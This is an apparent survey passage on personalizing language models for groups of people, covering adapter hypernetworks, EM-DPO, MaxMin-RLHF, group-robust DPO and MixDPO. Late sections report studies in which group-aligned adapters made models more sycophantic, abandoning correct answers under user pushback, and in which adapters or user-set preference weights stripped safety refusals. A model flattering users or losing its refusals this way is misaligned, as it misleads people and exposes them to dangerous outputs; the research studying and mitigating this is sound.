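Nearly all of Profile-to-PEFT's lead over trained adapters in text generation comes from rewriting tweets, and that result needs checking. Its ROUGE-L score on tweets is only 0.005 lower than its score on ROUGE-1, which counts matching words regardless of order. The difference is about 0.05 for every other method.

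Trained adapters did better on some tasks, such as predicting product ratings, where they were off by an average of 0.28 stars, compared with 0.38 for Profile-to-PEFT. A hypernetwork can still be useful even if trained adapters perform better. Tan and colleagues found that generating an adapter was 33 times faster than training one, and a developer can generate a new version whenever the group's preferences change.

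How well this works for a new group probably depends on who was in the training data. When Tan and colleagues tested on people unlike those in the training data, adding more training users barely helped, but drawing training users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of 10 raised the classification F1 score from about 0.51 to 0.56. A developer should therefore try to recruit from more communities, not just more people from the same ones.

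In *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed a hypernetwork that runs on a phone. High-end phones have 12 to 16 GB of memory in total, and the weights of one typical on-device language model take up 3.2 GB. That is enough memory to run the model but not to train an adapter for it.

To save space, the hypernetwork uses the phone's own language model, with a small shared adapter, to convert examples of the user's writing into one list of numbers. Separate small networks then generate each adapter matrix from this list. Each network reduces the list to a few coefficients and uses them to combine learned matrices. These learned matrices are shared across users, and the user's examples determine how much of each one to use.

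Most of the computation happens once, when the developer trains the hypernetwork on a server. This takes more computation than training an ordinary adapter, because the error has to pass back through two copies of the language model. The phone only has to process the user's examples once, save the adapter and delete the hypernetwork's extra parameters. Later prompts can leave out the examples, so they are shorter and answers start sooner.

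Augenstein and colleagues report that the generated adapters matched or beat both prompting and separately trained adapters on long pieces of personal writing. The hypernetwork also learned to imitate a model that had the user's examples in its prompt, so its clearest advantage over prompting is speed, though in principle it could also produce better answers.

Both hypernetworks learned from what people wrote or chose, not from preference pairs. Such data shows people's style more clearly than their judgement of two answers to a political question. A developer could replace the training error with the DPO loss on each group's pairs, using some pairs to generate the adapter and others to test it. The difficulty found with RBD would still apply. If the pairs contain little information about how a group differs, the hypernetwork can't reliably encode that difference in an adapter.

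### Conditioning the model on a set of examples

Neural processes are networks trained to make predictions from a small set of examples. Like a hypernetwork, a neural process adapts to a newcomer without further training, but it doesn't have to write an adapter. For preferences, it would work as follows:

1. Encode each of the group's preference pairs as a list of numbers.
2. Average the lists to get a summary s, so that the order of the pairs makes no difference.
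3. Give s to the reward model or policy along with the prompt.

During training, the developer splits each group's pairs in two. The network reads one half and predicts the choices in the other, which teaches it to extract useful information from a few pairs.

This is functional conditioning: the same shared network behaves as a different function for each summary. In a policy, s could rescale and shift the numbers h that pass through each layer:

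h′ = γ(s) × h + β(s),

where γ and β are small trained networks, this β is unrelated to the KL penalty, and the multiplication applies to each number separately. If γ doubles a feature linked to directness, for example, that feature has more influence on the answer. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each, a group's scales and shifts take about 0.5 MB, compared with 84 MB for the rank-16 adapter described earlier. They also give less control, because they can only strengthen, weaken or shift existing features, whereas an adapter can combine them in new ways.

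The closest method in these experiments is variational preference learning (VPL), which encodes a person's pairs and gives the result to a shared reward model. VPL adapts in 0.2 milliseconds once the language model has processed the pairs. LoRe, which has to fit its weights, takes roughly 100 milliseconds. But VPL was less accurate than the pooled reward model in every comparison by Lee and colleagues. For newcomers on PRISM, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 60.2% for the pooled model.

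One likely reason is that the reward model learns to ignore the summary when each person supplies few pairs. Bose and colleagues also found that VPL improved little when newcomers supplied more examples. VRF uses a similar encoder but did much better, perhaps because it can use the summary only to choose among shared reward directions. A developer who builds a neural process should check that its predictions get worse when it is given another group's examples. If they don't, the network hasn't learned anything specific to the group.

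## What if the groups are not labelled?

Developers often have preference pairs from many raters without knowing which raters belong together. If the data records which choices came from the same person, an algorithm can look for groups of people who choose alike while training an adapter for each group.

### Guessing the groups and training in turn

The usual tool is expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between guessing who belongs to which group and training on those guesses. It is older than language models, and *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) proposes a version for people's rankings. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with DPO. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with K policies, assumes K groups of equal size, and repeats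 three steps:

1. Calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each group, given the rater's choices.
2. Set each group's size to the average of these probabilities over all raters.
3. Train each group's policy on everybody's preference pairs, weighting each pair by the probability that its rater belongs to the group.

In step 1, the probability that rater i belongs to group k is

γᵢₖ = ηₖ · Pₖ(choice 1) · Pₖ(choice 2) · … ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups).

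Here ηₖ is the estimated share of raters in group k. Pₖ is the probability of the rater's choice under group k's current policy, computed from the rewards that DPO's formula derives from that policy.

Suppose a rater has made three choices and there are two candidate groups:

| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under group 1's policy | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.224 |
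| Probability under group 2's policy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.072 |

If the two groups are the same size, the rater belongs to group 1 with probability 0.224/(0.224 + 0.072) ≈ 76%. The rater's three pairs therefore get a weight of 0.76 when training group 1's policy and 0.24 when training group 2's.

Suppose this round of training changes group 1's probabilities to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.5 and group 2's to 0.25, 0.35 and 0.55. Suppose also that the average chance of belonging to group 1, across all raters, is now 60%. The next calculation gives this rater a 91% chance of belonging to group 1. Over further rounds, raters' chances of belonging to each group usually move closer to 0% or 100% until they stop changing.

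The K policies can be LoRA adapters on one base model, but LoRA adapters initially leave the model unchanged, so all K policies start out identical. They would all assign the same probability to any given choice, so every rater would seem equally likely to belong to each group, and all the adapters would train on the same weighted data. The developer therefore has to start with a rough grouping of the raters. Chidambaram and colleagues get theirs from K-means clustering. They warn that EM is sensitive to its starting point, and suggest demographic information as another basis for the initial groups.

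### MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, also use EM to find groups of people, but they then train one policy for everybody.

They begin by arguing that a single reward model can't represent diverse groups. A reward model trained on pooled choices learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer X 90% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that prefers it 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 0.74, which is 0.16 from the majority's probability and 0.64 from the minority's, so the model's error is four times as large for the minority.

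Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version. The pooled reward's parameters differ from those of group u by at least

ε(1 − ηᵤ)/(4D),

where ηᵤ is the group's share of raters, ε measures how much more its choices stand out than those of other groups, and D limits the size of the text features. From this they derive a minimum loss of reward for the group when the policy follows the pooled reward. The published bound on that loss contains ε(1 − ηᵤ), but the proof squares the parameter difference, so this factor should be squared too. If ε is 0.1 and the group is tiny, the corrected bound is about a tenth of the published one. It still implies that small, distinctive groups lose out, though only when the reward model has no information about who is asking.

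MaxMin-RLHF therefore learns a separate reward model for each group. Its version of EM assigns each rater entirely to the group whose reward model best explains their choices, so all three pairs in the earlier example would go to group 1. This treats a 76% guess as certain, which matters less when each rater has made many choices.

The policy then maximizes the lowest of the groups' expected rewards, less the usual KL penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and uses PPO to improve the policy on that group's reward. Suppose there are three possible answers:

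| Answer | Majority's score | Minority's score | Average, weighted 80/20 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

Maximising the weighted average selects A, whereas MaxMin-RLHF selects C. With a separate adapter for each group, the majority could get A and the minority B, and both would score 9. MaxMin-RLHF learns several rewards but produces one compromise policy, which makes sense when there is no way to identify the user's group or when everyone must receive the same answer. A developer who wants to serve each group separately could keep the EM step and train an adapter on each reward instead.

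Comparing the groups' scores is also risky, because the Bradley–Terry model leaves the zero point of each reward arbitrary. For example, adding 5 to all the minority's scores would raise A's lower score to 7 and leave C's at 6, so the rule would now pick A.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimizing the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one, so a constant added to all of the group's rewards cancels out. Answer C gives each group a regret of 3 points, and answer A gives the minority a regret of 7, wherever the zero point is. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, the largest regret was 1.73 for their shared policy and 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

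### What the MaxMin experiments found

The small experiment used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of people cared only about positive sentiment and 20% cared only about brevity. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that a minority's wishes can go unmet even when they are easy to meet. However, the groups were not really in conflict, because a review can be both short and positive.

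The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three of the opposed preference pairs from *Personalized Soups*, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. Each group had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. EM had sorted every user correctly after four rounds, although Chakraborty and colleagues had set the number of groups to two.

They also trained single reward models on unequal numbers of users. The table shows the results for a majority who want answers a primary-school pupil could follow and a minority who want answers only a PhD student could follow. Win rates are against the original model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

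| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would. The other two pairs of groups showed a similar pattern. Averaged over all three pairs, the minority's win rate was 45% with a single reward at 10:1 and 57% with MaxMin-RLHF.

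Much of this difference may come from the data, since Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for their EM training. The fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on a 1:1 mix of the two groups' data. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate is higher than that baseline's by an average of 4.3 percentage points for the second group in each pair and 1.4 for the first. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so it's unclear whether the method improves on pooled training with balanced data.

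*MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

### Different groups can produce the same data

EM needs enough information about each rater to tell groups apart. In many datasets, each person compares only one pair of answers, and then even an unlimited number of raters may not be enough.

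Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with two groups of equal size and opposite rewards. Suppose group A gives answers X, Y and Z rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and group B gives them −2, 0 and 2. In a comparison of X and Y, 88% of group A and 12% of group B choose X, so the overall split is 50/50. Every other pair also splits 50/50, so the data looks exactly like that of an indifferent population.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers solves the problem in this example. Group A picks X 87% of the time, Y 12% and Z 2%, and group B does the reverse. Together they pick X 44% of the time, Y 12% and Z 44%, whereas an indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from earlier work in econometrics. The distribution of preferences is identifiable if infinitely many people each make one choice among three or more answers.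 This result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that those features vary enough, and that people choose according to the multi-answer form of the Bradley–Terry model.

One test of EM-DPO used simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and one choice per person. When people chose among three answers instead of two, accuracy for the opposite types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both. For the third type it fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plenty of data with the true labels reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. Three-way choices helped, but one choice per person still left the groups poorly separated. Some of the gain may come from a three-way choice holding more information than a two-way one.

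Observing several choices from the same person also helps. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that, in several models of choice, three choices per person are generally enough to recover the size of each type and how its members choose. Recovering one person's full reward function from pairwise comparisons takes far more, because the number of varied comparisons needed grows with the number of features in the reward.

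Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, propose asking some raters the same question twice. In the example above, two different people disagree about X and Y 50% of the time, but one person contradicts their own earlier answer only 21% of the time. The 29-point gap comes from lasting differences between people, because there would be no gap if everyone were just unsure. An even split can also arise when people with no preference have to choose, so Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting some raters abstain.

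Only lasting disagreement is a reason to train separate adapters. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee requires about 3,800 repeated pairs and 15,300 ordinary choices to classify a single question with 95% confidence when the question is 0.2 from the cut-offs. Their simulations used at most 64 repeated pairs per question, so the guarantee is probably very cautious. Real raters may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

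*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that anonymous choices don't reveal the average reward either. If 70% of people prefer X with a reward gap of 1 and 30% prefer Y with a gap of 5, X wins about 51% of comparisons. A reward fitted to the pooled choices therefore favours X, even though Y has the higher average reward.

### Matching the disagreement without finding groups

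Halpern and colleagues use pairwise calibrated rewards, a small set of reward functions with weights α that sum to one, and don't try to recover the true groups. For each pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first answer higher should equal the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer X, functions with a combined weight of 0.7 should score X higher. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the total weight and the share of people.

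They train the reward functions one at a time:

1. Train a reward function on the share of raters who prefer each answer.
2. Calculate how far the current set is from the real share on each pair.
3. Train another function on these errors, then readjust all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on held-out pairs stops falling.

If the first function ranks X above Y in the 70/30 example, it puts X's share at 100%, which is 30 points too high. The next function can reduce that error by ranking Y above X.

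The number of functions needed for an error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, so halving the permitted error doubles this upper bound. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. In tests on four datasets with reward models built from Llama-3-8B, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function that always picks one answer, and the gains tapered off at around six.

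That is fairly easy to achieve, since an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can match a 70/30 split exactly. The case for several reward functions is stronger in policy training, where each can be used to train a separate policy. A minority answer is then not lost when training pushes a policy further towards the majority answer.

The method also needs several raters for every pair. The human-rated datasets had about 3.5 to 7.6 raters per pair on average. With four raters, the observed share of raters who prefer one response has a standard error of 25 percentage points for an evenly split pair.

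The functions need not correspond to real people. Suppose 40% of people hold the minority view on a question about religion and 40% hold the minority view on a question about child-rearing, but the two views are unrelated, so only 16% hold both. Two reward functions would be perfectly calibrated if one rewarded the majority view on both questions with a weight of 0.6 and the other rewarded the minority view on both with a weight of 0.4. An adapter trained on the second function would suit only the 16%. Someone who agreed with its answers about religion might disagree with its answers about child-rearing.

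Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, show that adapters can also specialize without anyone defining groups. They trained five LoRA adapters together on a shared model. Each adapter wrote one answer to every problem, and when some answers were correct and others wrong, training reinforced one correct answer chosen at random. On Sudoku, at least one of the five answers was correct 80.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for five answers from a single adapter, even when that adapter had five times the rank. On 44.0% of the puzzles, exactly one of the five adapters was correct, and on only 6.0% were all five correct.

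A developer could train on preferences in a similar way, by rewarding a set of answers when at least one suits the rater, and then let users choose from the set. Nobody would need to know a user's group beforehand. But a correct Sudoku solution is correct for everyone, so it's uncertain whether the adapters would divide people's tastes as usefully as they divided puzzles.

### How many groups should there be?

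EM needs the number of groups, K, in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune.

If K is too small, groups with different preferences share an adapter, and the smaller one faces the same problem as under ordinary pooling. If K is too large, EM splits people with similar preferences, so each adapter learns from less data. Three groups with 3,000 pairs each would become six with about 1,500 each. Some of the extra groups may reflect only random differences between raters.

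Choosing the wrong number of groups, K, is especially harmful for MaxMin-RLHF. If K is too large, a handful of careless raters could form their own group, become the worst-off, and pull the shared policy towards their mistakes. EM can also merge a real minority into a larger group when K is too small. That minority then gets no protection, because it has no separate score for MaxMin-RLHF to use.

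More groups nearly always fit the training choices better, so a developer should judge the number of groups, K, on choices left out of training. The developer can use some of each rater's choices to infer the rater's likely group and the rest to test that group's predictions. A sensible K is the smallest value after which these predictions stop improving. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes a statistical model that estimates both the number of groups and their preferences from reviewers' rankings and ratings. Trying many values of K takes far more compute when each one requires training a new set of adapters, so it would make sense to choose K with small reward models first.

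This test is informative only if the groups differ enough. In the four-country simulation, where each person made 32 choices, models trained with the true labels had an average accuracy of 74.0%, only one percentage point above the 73.0% of a single pooled model. EM-DPO averaged 73.5%.

Sometimes the communities are known, but the developer can't maintain an adapter for each and has to decide which should share one. Wu (2026), in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, tested whether short training runs could guide this decision. The test used seven sources of maths and programming problems in place of communities, and these had to share four LoRA experts. Wu trained an adapter on one source at a time, measured how accuracy changed on all seven, and used the results to group the sources.

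Based on the measurements, this grouping should have beaten a grouping by subject by 2.0 percentage points, but it did 2.4 points worse. It was also no better than a default that trained every expert on an even mixture and used one of those experts for all seven sources. Wu trained each grouping only once, on a 2-billion-parameter model, and tested correctness on maths and code, which differs from preference. Even so, a developer should compare candidate groupings by training on them, because how two communities affect each other in a short trial may not predict how well they share an adapter.

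## Which groups gain, and what else changes in the model?

Adapters can serve some groups better than others, and they can also change behaviour that no group was asked about. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They aligned each of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to 13 groups of Americans by three methods, for 156 versions in total. The groups divide people along five axes: politics, gender, education, income and marital status.

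### Turning survey answers into preference pairs

The groups' opinions come from OpinionQA, which links questions from a large Pew survey panel to individual people's answers. Survey answers aren't conversations, so Zhao and colleagues converted them in four steps:

1. A language model rewrote each question as a message someone might send to a chatbot, without mentioning the answer options.
2. The same model wrote replies that each argued for one option. A filter removed replies that refused or hedged.
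3. For each group, a reply arguing for the group's most common survey answer became the preferred answer. A reply arguing for any other option became the rejected one.
4. The researchers dropped questions on which all the groups on an axis had the same most common answer, and made 30 pairs from each remaining question.

Training used the same questions and the same number of pairs for every group on an axis, from 13,500 pairs for each gender to 28,170 for each political group. The number of pairs differs between axes, so only comparisons within an axis are fair.

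Each group got two rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained with DPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate the preferred replies and doesn't use the rejected ones. The third method left the weights unchanged and put a one-line persona in the prompt.

The test used 265 other survey questions. For each question, Zhao and colleagues checked which option's replies a model assigned the highest probability, without having it generate text. They counted a match if that option was the group's most common answer.

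### Every group gained, but some gained more

Averaged over all groups and models, the match rate rose from 40% to 47% with DPO, to 45% with SFT, and to only 41% with the persona prompt.

A model could raise its match rate just by favouring answers that are popular with everybody. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions on which two groups have different most common answers:

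| Method | Chose its own group's answer | Chose the other group's answer | Gap, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 2.1 points |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% | 7.4 points |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 12.7 points |

Ali and colleagues' experiment lacked this check, which shows that the DPO adapters learned something specific to each group. The gap was widest on politics, at 26.8 points, and narrowest on marital status, at 7.2. But even the DPO models failed to pick their own group's most common answer about six times in ten.

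All 13 groups gained from DPO, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened on every axis. The figures below are averages over the four base models.

| Axis | Gap before | Gap after | Best served after DPO | Worst served after DPO | Clear difference in gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 5.6 points | 11.7 points | Democrats, 53.4% | Republicans, 41.7% | Yes |
| Gender | 1.8 | 4.6 | Women, 48.2% | Men, 43.6% | Yes |
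| Marital status | 0.4 | 4.2 | Never married, 49.1% | Married or partnered, 44.9% | Yes |
| Income | 0.8 | 3.2 | Low, 49.4% | High, 46.2% | No |
| Education | 2.1 | 2.9 | Some college, 48.4% | High school or less, 45.5% | No |

The political result is the most convincing. Democrats gained 6.1 points more than Republicans, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 11.4, and they gained more in all four models. Women also clearly gained more than men, but because they started slightly behind, the gap between them grew by only 2.8 points, which could be chance. For marital status, the interval of 0.1 to 6.7 points barely excludes zero, and this was one of 11 comparisons.

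Zhao and colleagues don't treat an unequal gain as proof of unfairness. Instruction-tuned models tend to lean towards liberal views, so a Republican adapter may have to change the model's answers more. Some groups may also hold less consistent opinions, which would make their answers harder to learn. Republican users get the less accurate adapter in either case, but the explanation matters for choosing a remedy.

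### Did the adapters make the models more sycophantic?

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement. Preference training can encourage it, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Zhao and colleagues used seven measures, and none of the test prompts named a group.

Three measures used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Other users had judged these posters to be at fault. A language model rated the tested model's replies from 1 to 5 on emotional validation, hedging, and acceptance of the poster's version of events. The other four measures came from two tests with factual questions. In one, the user hinted at a right or wrong answer. In the other, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

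The table gives the averages for the two political groups under DPO. The last column is "yes" where all 13 groups differed by more than chance.

| Measure | Democrat adapter | Republican adapter | Clear differences among groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation, 1–5 | 2.93 | 2.66 | Yes |
| Hedging, 1–5 | 3.23 | 3.32 | No |
| Accepting the author's account, 1–5 | 4.39 | 4.41 | No |
| Accuracy lost when the user misleads | 4.3 points | 5.7 points | No |
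| Average accuracy change over all hints | 4.2 points | 2.5 points | No |
| Questions where a challenge turned a right answer wrong | 10% | 13% | Yes |
| Overall accuracy lost after a challenge | −7.9 points | −3.7 points | Yes |

The negative numbers in the last row mean that accuracy rose, because the models corrected more wrong answers than they spoiled right ones.

In every group, adaptation affected different forms of sycophancy differently. Compared with the unadapted models, the Democrat adapters validated the author more in three of the four models, but they accepted the author's account less and abandoned fewer correct answers. The Republican adapters validated the author less in all four models and became no better at standing by a correct answer. Validation rose with a group's level of education.

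A single sycophancy score would hide much of this because the changes cancel out. Nine of the 52 DPO adapters would look unchanged on a combined score, even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation.

Some of these changes may be moral judgement rather than flattery. In one post, a man left work for five hours because his 92-year-old grandmother was in hospital, and his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. The Democrat adapter defended him and suggested that the employer had a staffing problem, while the Republican adapter pointed to workplace policies. The most similar training question asked whether people had cut their working hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was yes among Democrats and no among Republicans. The adapters may therefore have turned reports of what people had done into advice about what others should do. But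 the question was only weakly similar to the post, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it caused the replies.

SFT changed the models' manner much more than DPO did. All 52 SFT adapters hedged less than their base model, by more than a point on the five-point scale. This is probably because every training reply argued for one side without hedging, and SFT imitates whatever the replies have in common. DPO compares two equally blunt replies, so it does little to reward a change in bluntness. DPO also matched the group better than SFT in 83% of cases, although each method used only one learning rate and a different rate might narrow the difference. DPO is probably the better choice for changing a model's opinions but not its manner, with training pairs that differ only in opinion.

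Zhao and colleagues trained each adapter with only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences between groups might not reappear in a second run. They also didn't train adapters for randomly chosen sets of people. Comparing against those would help separate the effect of a group's opinions from the effect of training on any opinionated data.

The persona prompt was a weak baseline. It contained a single label, while each adapter learned from thousands of pairs. It also described the user as a member of the group, but didn't instruct the model to answer as a member would. A prompt containing some of the group's real survey answers would be a much fairer test of prompting.

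### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

One remedy for unequal service is to focus training on the groups the model currently serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) do this with a variant of DPO in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their method, abbreviated GRPO, is unrelated to group-relative policy optimization.

The method trains one policy for all the groups and names the user's group in the prompt. The policy can therefore answer each group differently, unlike MaxMin-RLHF's single compromise. Training aims to minimize the largest of the groups' losses:

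1. Give each group g a weight α_g, with the weights summing to one.
2. Multiply each weight by exp(ηL_g), where L_g is the group's current DPO loss and η sets the speed. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one again.
3. Update the policy on the weighted losses, then return to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.8. With η at 0.5, the second group's weight rises to 55% after one round. If the losses stayed the same, it would reach 88% after ten rounds.

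Ramesh and colleagues tested a version with a squared loss on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over five runs, the worst-served country had lower loss and higher accuracy than under ordinary training, and losses were more equal across countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two whose weights increased were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so the worst-served group isn't always the smallest.

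In simulations where two groups differed only in size, weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size worked nearly as well as the robust method. The robust method had a larger advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that mixes the two aims. They also say the method helps little when groups have similar amounts of data and preferences that are equally hard to learn.

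A high loss doesn't always mean that the model serves a group poorly. If a group's members split 60/40 on every question, even a perfect model of that group has a loss of 0.67. For a group that splits 95/5, the minimum is 0.20. The method would keep adding weight to the divided group even though further training can't help it, and it could neglect a united group whose loss was still well above its minimum. Comparing each group's loss with its minimum would avoid this, but a developer would have to estimate that minimum.

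Reweighting the groups also helps only when they share parameters. If each group has its own adapter, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a larger weight only makes that adapter's updates bigger. To improve, the Republican adapters would need better or more varied data, or a better training setup. If the groups share a basis, giving an unusual group more weight could pull the shared directions towards preferences that the basis would otherwise leave out.

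*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) leaves the weights alone and changes how reinforcement learning scores each answer. It compares an answer's reward with the rewards typical of the same preference group, so groups whose rewards vary a lot don't outweigh groups whose rewards vary little. LambdaMix similarly normalizes each objective separately.

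### Modelling how strongly people hold a preference

MixDPO, by Imai and colleagues, doesn't need group labels. Ordinary DPO uses one value of β for every pair, which assumes that all raters respond equally sharply to a difference in quality. MixDPO learns a whole distribution of β values and averages over it:

loss = −log E[σ(βh)],

where E is the average over β, and h is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one.

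Suppose the policy gets a pair badly wrong, with h = −20. With β fixed at 0.1, the model gives the rater's actual choice a 12% chance. If β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, the chance is 21%, because the rater may have had only a weak preference. The pair's gradient is then about a quarter as large as with β fixed.

This is sensible if surprising choices come from people with weak preferences. It could hurt a minority with firm views, because their choices are also surprising to a model trained mostly on the majority. Since β is always positive, MixDPO assumes that all people rank the answers in the same order and differ only in how strong their preferences are, so it can't represent two groups that want opposite things.

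Imai and colleagues report gains for every subgroup they examined in the PRISM dataset, including those defined by age, gender, education and employment. They measured the difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers. A bigger difference doesn't necessarily mean the model ranks more pairs correctly, and MixDPO's changing β can affect the size of the difference.

The experiments used two distributions for β, log-normal and gamma. The table gives win rates against a model without preference training, judged by GPT-4-Turbo. HH is the HH-RLHF dataset.

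| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gamma version did much worse than DPO on HH, so the choice of distribution matters a lot. The 11.2-point gain on PRISM is uncertain, because a second table in the same paper lists 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version, a gain of 5.3 points. The log-normal version adds only about 2% to training time and is easy to try with adapters. But the evidence that it improves DPO in general is stronger than the evidence that it protects a particular group.

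### Can an adapter remove the model's refusals?

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before anyone adds an adapter, and later training can undo this. According to *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026), LoRA adapters trained on a specialist subject remove the model's refusals of harmful prompts. *CSULoRA* (2026) cites earlier findings that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's safety.

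Preference data carries a similar risk. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalization methods on three preference datasets and found that personalization could introduce up to 20% safety misalignment. Zhao and colleagues' training data could have the same effect because their filter removed every refusal, but they didn't test the adapters on dangerous requests.

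The simplest protection is to include refusals in the adapter's training data. *You Snooze, You Lose* points out that developers often lack good safety data, or can no longer use the original training data because of privacy rules or licences. Its method instead repairs the adapter after training. *CSULoRA* also corrects the trained adapter, without changing its rank.

A developer could also adapt a technique from MOSAIC, which stores each safety rule in a few learned tokens. Peng and colleagues penalize the KL divergence between the model's answers with and without those tokens on harmless requests, to prevent unnecessary refusals. The same penalty could keep an adapted model close to the base model on dangerous requests. The developer would need a list of such requests but no new example answers, since the base model's answers serve as the target.

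Methods that let users choose preference weights also let them deliberately lower the weight on harmlessness. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 10 on helpfulness and −5 on harmlessness, while a refusal scores 0 and 5. The dangerous answer gets the higher weighted total when helpfulness has more than half the weight.

In LambdaMix's tests, the average reward score for harmlessness varied by about two points across the settings. This doesn't show how often the model would comply with a dangerous request at the lowest setting. A minimum weight on harmlessness would reduce the risk, but a harmful answer could still score well overall if it were helpful enough. A rule that excludes certain answers before weighing would be more reliable.

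### Disagreement within a group

An adapter that represents a group's most common view can misrepresent many of its members. Suppose a group splits 40/35/25 over three survey answers. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the first answer is preferred in all 30 pairs, so the adapter learns to reject the views of 60% of the group. Ramesh and colleagues also treat the most common answer as the winner, so the country data in their experiment has the same problem.

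If the developer keeps only the most common answer, the data looks the same whether the group is split or unanimous. This loses more information than ordinary pooling, which preserves the split. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) warns that this kind of majority voting can silence minorities.

The categories also merge some groups and leave others out. Zhao and colleagues counted independents who lean towards a party as members of that party and dropped those who don't lean either way. They also put divorced, separated and widowed people in one group.

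A developer could make the pairs reflect the split. For a question that divides a group 60/40, the first answer would be marked as preferred in 18 of the 30 pairs and the second in 12. DPO would still exaggerate the split at its usual β, so the developer would also need a larger β or several adapters for the same group. Zhao and colleagues say that steering a model towards a group doesn't require reproducing the group's internal disagreement. That is reasonable for a chatbot that must take one position, but users should know that they are hearing the group's most common view, not the view of every member.

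### Should some behaviour be out of the adapters' reach?

There is a good case for protecting factual accuracy and refusals of seriously dangerous requests. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* suggests that assuming shared preferences may be reasonable for factuality and safety, though a poor assumption elsewhere. Few people would want their group's adapter to make the model give up correct answers more easily, and an adapter can reflect any group's opinions on family or politics without doing so.

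LoRA makes some of this protection easy to build, because the base weights never change. A classifier could detect dangerous requests and send them to the base model with the adapter switched off, and another check could examine the finished answer. Factual accuracy is harder to protect this way because many questions mix facts and values. A developer would therefore have to test each adapter's accuracy before releasing it.

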